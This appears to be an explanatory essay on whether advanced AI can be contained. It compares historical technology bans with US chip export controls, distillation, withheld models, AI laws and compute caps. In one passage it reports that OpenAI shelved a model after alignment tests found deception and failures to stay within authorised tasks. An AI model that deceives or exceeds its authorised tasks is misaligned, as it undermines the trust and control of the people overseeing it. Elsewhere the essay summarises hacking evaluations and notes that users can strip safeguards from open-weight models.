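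Memorable accidents can also turn people against a technology. Opponents of nuclear power often cite Fukushima, although AI Impacts points out that they might do so whatever their real reasons were. Germany reversed its position on nuclear power soon after the accident, which is better evidence that Fukushima mattered. But an accident alone is not enough, since Chernobyl led Italy to close its reactors while France kept building them.

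Part of the difference was who made the decision. Mokyr observes that people can refuse to buy a new product but cannot use the market to stop their neighbours from buying it. Those who fear a technology therefore try to move the decision from the market to a parliament, a court, a regulator or a referendum, and worries about health and safety almost always lead to such a move. After Chernobyl, Italy held a referendum, while in France the decision was made by the government, which wanted reactors.

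Regulators have reason to be cautious because, like the ethics boards that oversee challenge trials, they get the blame for harm but little credit for benefits. AI Impacts thinks this helps explain how they can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars. But their caution also depends on what the government wants from them. The American nuclear regulator had the same incentive in 2026 and still approved new reactors.

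### Twelve cases compared

These explanations suggest six conditions that should make containment easier. The scores below are judgements, and "partly" covers a good deal of disagreement.

| Case | Chokepoint | Visible violations | Available substitute | Gains no single actor can capture | No rival outside | Before wide use | How long it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on English presses, 1586–1695 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | About 100 years, with gaps |
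| Ribbon loom ban in Saxony, 1720–1765 | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | 45 years in law |
| French ban on printed cottons, 1686–1759 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | 73 years in law, with heavy smuggling |
| British export ban on cotton machines, 1774–1843 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | 69 years in law, but a delay of perhaps a few years |
| Japanese gun controls, from 1607 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | About 250 years |
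| Ban on bombing from the air, from 1899 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | About 5 years |
| Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | 58 years so far, with four more states armed |
| Biological weapons ban, from 1972 | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | 54 years so far without large-scale use |
| Blinding laser ban, from 1995 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | 31 years so far |
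| CFC phase-out, from 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 39 years so far |
| German reactor closures, from 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | 15 years so far |
| Restraint on solar geoengineering | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No full programme so far |

Several scores are debatable. English readers could buy books from London as a substitute for those from provincial presses, but someone with a forbidden pamphlet to print had no substitute. An ally's nuclear guarantee only partly substitutes for having a bomb, as Britain and France decided. German reactors earned money for their owners, while much of the benefit of cleaner air went to the public. For geoengineering, "visible" refers to a full programme, since a small balloon is easy to miss.

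Seven of these restrictions largely achieved their aims: those on English presses, Japanese guns, the spread of nuclear weapons, blinding lasers, CFCs, German reactors and geoengineering. The restrictions on the ribbon loom, printed cottons, machine exports and bombing did not. The ban on biological weapons had mixed results because of the Soviet programme.

If "partly" counts as meeting a condition, the clearest difference is in outside rivals. All four failures had a serious rival beyond the restriction's reach, compared with three of the seven successes. Five successes and one failure had a chokepoint, and six successes and two failures had a substitute. Violations were at least partly visible in every success, but also in three of the failures, including the French ban, where women wore the banned cottons openly.

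Acting early does not distinguish the successes from the failures, since it occurred in three of each. Only geoengineering fully meets the condition that no single actor can capture the gains, so the table offers little evidence on whether that condition matters.

None of the successful cases met all six conditions. The restrictions on nuclear weapons and German reactors left some rivals unbound, and Japanese villagers had no good substitute for a gun. Blinding lasers and geoengineering had no chokepoint.

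The table cannot prove that any of these conditions caused a restriction to succeed. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and there are only twelve cases. Even the clearest pattern, that all four clear cases with no outside rival were successes, could be luck. If having no outside rival made no difference, four cases picked at random from the eleven clear ones would all be successes about 11 percent of the time (35 in 330). Changing the doubtful score for English presses to "no" would raise this to 21 percent. Anyone who checks six conditions has a fair chance of finding one pattern this strong by accident.

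Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to score a case fairly. For example, a substitute looks more adequate once people have switched to it. Most of the cases are famous, so the table, like the surveys, underrepresents forgotten projects.

It also leaves out how much people wanted the technology. The bans on bombing and blinding lasers have similar scores, but aircraft soon became too valuable to give up, while blinding lasers did not. Demand also mattered in Japan, where peace removed much of the need for guns.

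### Do restrictions against physical danger last longer?

So far, restrictions meant to prevent physical danger have not outlasted those with other aims. The two longest-lasting restrictions in the table, Japan's limits on guns and England's on presses, protected rulers' authority. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have to stay in force until 2041 to last even as long as the French ban on printed cottons, which protected livelihoods. But most of the restrictions against danger are recent and still in force, so nobody knows how long they will last.

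The restrictions that worked seem to have had more cooperation across borders. Ozone loss threatened people everywhere, so every government had a reason to join the phase-out of CFCs. Basel's manufacturers had no such reason to protect Saxony's weavers, and gained customers when Saxony kept the ribbon loom out.

Restrictions based on danger can end when people's fears change. The rules on recombinant DNA loosened as biologists became less afraid of accidents, and some members left the landmine convention as they became more afraid of Russia.

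Some restrictions meant to prevent harm last partly because they exempt the uses people would miss most. According to Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?*, more than 38 countries ban or restrict the pesticide DDT, but a 2001 international convention still allows its use against disease-carrying insects such as mosquitoes. The CFC phase-out likewise included a temporary exemption for asthma inhalers.

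Motives are also harder to separate than the categories suggest. Mokyr notes that American meatpackers supported federal inspection laws in 1890 and 1891 in the name of consumer protection, but were trying to hold off competition from meat shipped in refrigerated railway cars. Mixed motives may help a restriction last, as they probably did for the restrictions on CFCs, whose producers stood to profit from selling the substitutes.

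## What have restrictions on AI achieved so far?

Restrictions on AI have delayed some models by weeks or months and outlawed a few uses, but they have not stopped developers from building more capable models. American export controls are the strictest of these measures and have probably had the largest effect. Companies have held models back only briefly, and most new laws require developers to disclose what they do but do not limit what they build.

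### American controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Only a few companies can make the best chips, so their supply is easier to control. The restrictions are meant to limit the spread of AI by denying Chinese companies the compute needed for frontier models.

US restrictions on chips have not been consistent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the outgoing Biden administration introduced a worldwide licensing system for chips and the weights of some AI models in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the system, after industry and allied governments protested. In November 2026 it formally repealed most of the system, including the control on model weights.

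Chinese companies have obtained restricted computing power by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules. Senators also asked about its sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The scale of the shipments is still unknown (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls*, 2026), just as nobody knew how much machinery smugglers took out of Britain in the 1830s.

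Engineers in China can use the chips without importing them by renting access over the internet to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The American government now suggests that some of these arrangements were already illegal, a view that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

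### The rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it brings remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a Chinese parent. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American.

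"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The threshold still leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power to run models and train modest ones, but not to train a frontier model in a reasonable time at one site. Splitting the work among several sites would not help, because the rule counts linked data centres together. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers would take about seven months to do that much work, and about six years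 to do ten times as much.

It is too early to see the rule's effect on models. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rental market shows some early signs of an effect, as Asian data centres have begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, according to The Business Times, though the rule may not be the cause.

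### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight models and the frontier is a rough guide to how many months Chinese laboratories are behind. Three organisations regularly estimate this gap. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index and publishes the results on its page *Open-weight models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tests models for the American government. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), focused on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

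| Estimate | Models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General ability | About 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

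CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the general ability of an American model from December 2025 and the hacking ability of one from February 2026. That is a lag of about six months in general ability and four months in hacking.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI, which also used private tests, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

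How far Chinese models trail American ones also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). A week later, British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind overall.

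A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. CAISI estimates ability with a formula first developed for exams:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ))

P is the chance that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts θ to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of completing a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). On a task that DeepSeek's model completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

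### Did the controls cause the lag?

After four years of restrictions, Chinese laboratories are roughly four to ten months behind American companies. They might have been behind anyway, since the American companies started earlier and have more money. The restrictions have therefore delayed them by at most four to ten months, unless they would otherwise have overtaken the Americans.

Estimates of training compute are consistent with a shortage of chips at Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2.5, but a smaller budget could also explain them. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about eleven times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index, 148 against 150. Moonshot therefore made up for most of the missing compute, at least on these tests.

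Better evidence that chips matter comes from people familiar with Moonshot, who told reporters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power (The Business Times). This is a forecast from unnamed sources about a loss that has not happened, and they may have reasons to exaggerate, such as wanting the rule relaxed.

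Even if the forecast is right, the average lag would grow by less than it suggests. Suppose each Moonshot model is six months behind on the day of its release and the frontier advances steadily. The company's best model would be nine months behind on average with releases every six months, and twelve months behind with releases every twelve, reaching eighteen just before the next release. The increase would be larger if less compute also made each new model weaker, which seems likely.

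### Distillation as a leak

Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by using American models. In a process called distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and only text crosses the border, so chip controls don't prevent distillation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to block distillation, apparently with some success. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards, according to a person quoted anonymously by The Business Times. The new chip rule could push the release into 2027. But GLM-5.5 also has about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November instead, and a project of that size could easily have run late without any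 American interference.

Moonshot reportedly responded to the same safeguards by distilling models from Google and Meta (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Two companies acting alone therefore cannot stop distillation. But those two companies, Google and Meta are all American, so a single American rule could cover them, whereas the German cities that banned the ribbon loom had no power over Basel.

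Distillation may not copy every ability equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking. One plausible reason is that American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves fewer answers to copy.

### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. AISI said the model was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing.

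On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The public had therefore waited six to ten weeks for this level of ability, depending on when in April the count starts. Anthropic still limited how the model could be used after this release. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

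For people defending computer systems, the more important delay is the time until an open-weight model is equally capable, because its users can remove any safeguards. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" and put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It warned that this might not predict when open-weight models would match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could already turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

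OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cites problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead, so the delay was about a month, although the public never got GPT-6.1.

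Both decisions count as restraint, since each company had a finished model that it could have sold. They are evidence that some pauses are possible despite competition. But both companies kept developing new models while holding back a release, and both set their own standards, which they can change.

### Laws on use and disclosure

The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. The amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

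American states have mostly required disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Payper's *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. An Illinois law will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

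None of these state laws limits how capable a model may be. California's law has probably changed companies' behaviour only slightly so far, because many already had safety frameworks. The laws may matter more later, if the incident reports give legislators grounds for stricter rules.

### Proposals that nobody has adopted

Governments and companies have not adopted any of the broader proposals to halt AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index at its release, and GPT-5.5 scored 158 three years later. That 32-point increase is four times the gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

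In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar now prioritizes a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. On 12 November several non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to block five companies from further developing the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and the court has not ruled.

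Britain's proposal is international but milder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The compact as described would not cap what anyone may build.

### The degree of containment reached

The clearest result so far is delay. When a company holds back a frontier model, it reaches the public a month or two late, and open-weight models of similar ability follow some months after that. American controls probably account for part of that further delay, but nobody has shown how much.

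Only a few companies have the most capable AI models at any one time, but those capabilities soon spread, unlike nuclear weapons. Anyone can now download a model about as capable as the previous year's best. Export controls on AI chips have worked better, since Chinese companies have had to smuggle the chips or rent them abroad.

Some uses of AI are restricted, but enforcement depends on who runs the model. Anthropic can filter requests to Claude Fable 5 for as long as it operates the service, but Z.ai cannot filter requests to copies of GLM-5.2 on other people's computers. Europe's ban on nudification apps will be hard to enforce against open-weight image models for the same reason. No restriction has yet permanently prevented the development of a given level of AI capability.

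## Do the arguments that advanced AI cannot be restricted hold up?

Governments and companies have tried only mild restrictions on AI, so the modest results do not show whether stronger restrictions could work. Skeptics argue from the history of technology, the way inventions happen, rivalry between states, the falling cost of AI and the difficulty of defining it. All five are reasons to expect restriction to be hard or temporary, but none shows that every restriction would fail.

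*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the main debates about AI's future as philosophical disagreements about technological change rather than about material facts. That fits the arguments from history and invention fairly well. But the argument from cost depends on how fast training gets cheaper, which researchers can measure, though not yet precisely.

### Useful technologies always spread

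Under Suleyman's law of spread, useful technologies proliferate, and Transformer's essay *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* offers a reason. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, urged the Doge to act against the city's printers, who were selling Ovid to young girls and ruining the scribes. The Doge ignored him. The essay argues that such campaigns fail because the winners outnumber the losers. British textiles employed as many as a million people, but never more than a few thousand were active Luddites, and far more people stood to gain from cheap cloth. Junior lawyers may likewise object to legal AI, but most people will welcome lower fees.

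This is a good explanation of why workers have rarely kept a machine out for long, and it applies directly to attempts to protect jobs from AI. But even these attempts differ from the Luddites', according to the essay, because AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence.

The explanation applies only when most people gain, so it does not cover a catastrophe, in which nearly everyone loses. The restrictions on CFCs and nuclear weapons are closer precedents, and they worked much better than the bans on looms. A reader replying to the essay adds that a fear is not unfounded just because it resembles an older, mistaken one.

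The failed bans are still relevant, though, because whether a machine eventually proved beneficial did not affect how hard it was to suppress at the time. People evaded the French ban on printed cottons because they wanted the cloth, and people want AI too. They can already see its benefits, while many of them doubt the forecasts of catastrophe. The record is therefore good evidence that strong demand is hard to suppress, but weak evidence about what people would do if most of them feared a catastrophe.

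Some writers overstate how often technologies have been contained. The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) argues that society has often withdrawn technologies after releasing them, citing London's electric taxis of 1897 and the Concorde airliner. But the taxis were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses, so nobody had to contain them. Leaded petrol, another of his examples, is a real case of containment. It improved engine performance, yet countries had phased it out worldwide by 2021, though drivers could switch to unleaded fuel.

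### What can be invented will be invented

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture. On this view, if people neglect one route to a capability, general progress will in time make that route easy or open another. Bostrom notes that the conjecture could be false if some possible technology is too difficult ever to develop, or if people never develop one that they could have.

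In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate the whole economy.

People who argue that advanced AI cannot be restricted mainly cite how often people invent the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies.

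Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone. But governments never tried to agree on a ban on telephones, so the example does not show what such a ban would have done. Lists of things invented twice also leave out technologies that nobody built, which are the cases that would count against the claim that technology cannot be restricted.

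Useful inventions also often go unused for a long time. Katja Grace points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Luke Drago replies to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism* that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. These cases suggest that economic forces are weaker than Barnett and colleagues assume, but they are not evidence that people can resist those forces, since nobody chose to delay penicillin.

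One of Mechanize's own examples supports the view that AI can be restricted. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. If models appear soon after there is enough compute to train them, a government that controls the compute can influence when they appear.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but argue that nuclear power had good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. This narrows their claim to saying that nobody can forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. Drago objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because they could say that any technology people gave up lacked decisive advantages.

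The argument that technologies cannot be contained is hard to apply to nuclear weapons, which its proponents call the true test. Nobody prevented the bomb from being built, but most of the countries that explored building one have none today.

Encryption is a better example for Mechanize. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a government backdoor, but the policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. This is a close precedent for trying to recall an open-weight model, but a poor one for limiting the training of new models, because encryption software ran on ordinary computers.

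Both versions of the convergence argument also leave room for delay. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that delay may be possible. Bostrom's conjecture has no dates, so a century-long pause would not contradict it. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Grace complains that people assume a temporary halt is impossible because a permanent one is.

The timing could matter a great deal. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that at some level of technology, civilisation is almost certain to be devastated by default. If both this and the completion conjecture are true, people need a way to protect themselves before they reach that level. Convergence makes it unlikely that anyone could prevent advanced AI forever while research continues, but it is a weak argument against delaying it for decades.

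### Whoever stops is overtaken

Allan Dafoe, who leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks competition can make technology seem out of human control. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that technology merely opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe developed the theory to settle a dispute between scholars who study one invention closely and find people making choices, and scholars who study centuries and find trends that nobody chose. He compares the second group to someone who notices that tides follow the moon but cannot explain how. Both groups can be right, because a society can choose freely until a rival that chose differently grows strong enough to take its resources. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that states adopt technology faster when they compete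 harder with other states, because they fear attack or coercion.

Dafoe's main case is Tokugawa Japan. He is wrong that the Japanese forgot how to make guns, but Perry's warships did end Japan's freedom to forgo new technology. He argues that Japan's choice could last only until the West forced a different one, which took more than two centuries. If the United States alone stopped developing AI, Chinese laboratories could catch up in less than a year, given how far behind they are now.

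But competition spreads technologies that strengthen the people who use them, and it is less clear what it does to a technology that might destroy them. Grace examines this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, which costs 1 unit. If only one builds and nothing goes wrong, the builder takes the other's 10 units. If anyone builds, there is also a chance p of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units. The average payoffs to one player are:

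| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |
| Do not build | 0 | −10 |

With no risk of disaster (p = 0), this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. At p = 50 percent, building alone gives −1 and building together gives −6, so the best choice is to copy the rival. If disaster is certain, nobody gains from building.

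Under the formulas, building first is worthwhile only if p is below 45 percent, and matching a rival who builds is worthwhile only if p is below 90 percent. If p is between those figures, the players have no reason to race as long as each trusts the other not to.

In Grace's made-up numbers, extinction is no worse than defeat by a rival. If extinction is instead scored at −100, building first is worthwhile only when the risk of extinction is below about 8 percent (9/110). Matching a rival is still worthwhile up to 90 percent, because a rival who builds exposes both players to the disaster anyway. The 90 percent figure assumes that a second project adds no risk. If one project carries a 10 percent risk and two together carry 20 percent, staying out is better even when the rival builds (−19 against −21).

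Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed at the time put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 percent. In that range, whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much worse the players think extinction is than defeat. Players also act on their own estimates of the risk, so a leader who puts it at 1 percent will want to build first even if the true figure is 50 percent.

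Grace's more detailed model lets players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival is racing, and AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety. A player still does best by working entirely on safety, because half the benefit of that work goes to the rival, who will probably win. This assumes that the rival uses the research, and Grace does not think the models are very good. They do show that a player does not always have to race just because a rival is racing.

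Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against stopping alone but a much weaker one against stopping together. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both sides gain from an agreement that both keep, so a lot depends on whether each could check that the other is complying.

### AI keeps getting cheaper

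Few companies can make the chips that frontier models depend on. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. It prints the circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three firms make nearly all of the fast memory that AI chips need. A few governments could therefore agree to cut the supply of new chips quickly, and a country outside the agreement would probably need years to replace these suppliers. But the millions of chips already in data centres would keep working for years.

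Training at the frontier is also expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final run alone would cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few developers can afford this, so a government would have only a small number to watch.

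The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, however, because researchers find more efficient methods. Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute needed has fallen by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but describes its method as quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60.

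These rates determine how long a limit on compute could hold. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations to train today, and that governments cap training at 10²⁵. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the number of years before someone could train the model within the cap is

t = log(10²⁷ / 10²⁵) / log(g)

A single consumer graphics chip can do roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so the same method gives the time until one such chip would be enough:

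| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the model fits under the cap | Years until one consumer chip could train it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 6.6 | 19 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 12 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 7 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 6 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 3 |

The last column does not account for the small memory of consumer chips, which would lengthen the wait, or for improvements in the chips, which would shorten it. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip was enough.

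A cap might also slow gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such changes, the adoption of the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is right, small secret projects would gain less from new methods than the table assumes. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, and nobody knows whether the next improvements will also depend on scale.

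A cap on compute would slow progress at the frontier even if efficiency kept improving at its present rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, growth in compute accounts for roughly 50 to 70 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale, and freezing compute would remove that share.

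Governments could try to slow the rest by limiting the publication of new methods. Grace suggests a journal could verify a result and announce that it exists without releasing the details. Physicists made a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany. Such an arrangement would be harder now because many companies in several countries work on AI. Engineers can also carry methods to a new employer in their heads, as British artisans once did.

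The argument from diffusion is correct that a fixed limit on compute would eventually stop working. At the rates above, a limit could work for about one year to two decades, depending mainly on how fast efficiency improves and how far governments can lower the limit.

### Could rivals check on each other?

The largest training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. To carry out 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 290,000 H100 chips. The chips and their cooling would use about 400 megawatts, enough for more than 300,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁵ operations in the same time would need only 2,900 chips and about 4 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply.

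Proposals for verification usually begin with a register of advanced chips, since only a few factories make them. Inspectors would visit data centres to count the chips and would use satellite images and electricity records to look for undeclared sites. Some proposals would add hardware that reports a chip's location.

Inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. One idea is for developers to save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that inspectors could repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's records. Inspectors could work inside a secure facility, so the developer would not have to reveal its methods to a rival. No government has tested such a system at the scale a treaty would require.

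Like the IAEA's nuclear inspections, such a system could miss secret sites, especially if the owners built them from smuggled chips. A bomb still takes kilograms of enriched uranium, as it did in 1945, but the compute needed for a given model falls every year, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Verification therefore looks feasible for a ban on the very largest training runs, at least for several years, but much less so for a low cap on compute.

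### AI is too general to ban

Barnett and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity in almost every kind of economic activity, so it is hard to ban AI without banning much of modern computing. A narrower ban must define which systems it covers. Reason magazine objected to the Sanders and Casar bill on this point, arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

Governments could limit what people do with AI, how much compute developers use, or what a model is able to do:

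| Limit on | How the rule defines a violation | When inspectors could detect it | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use | A named activity, such as making fake nude images | After someone does it | People who run their own copy of a model |
| Compute | A number of operations | Before or during training | More efficient methods |
| Capability | A score on agreed tests | Usually after training | The dangerous model already exists |

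A limit on capability addresses the danger most directly, but developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model can do before training it. A limit on compute is easier to apply, though it restricts harmless models along with dangerous ones. The two could work together if models above the compute limit needed testing before release.

In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits on the total compute used to train a model and on the speed at which it runs. He estimates that training a model like GPT-4 takes about 10²⁵ operations, and that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second are enough to process text as fast as a person does. The speed limit matters because developers can now make a trained model more capable by giving it more compute when it answers questions, and a cap on training would not limit that compute.

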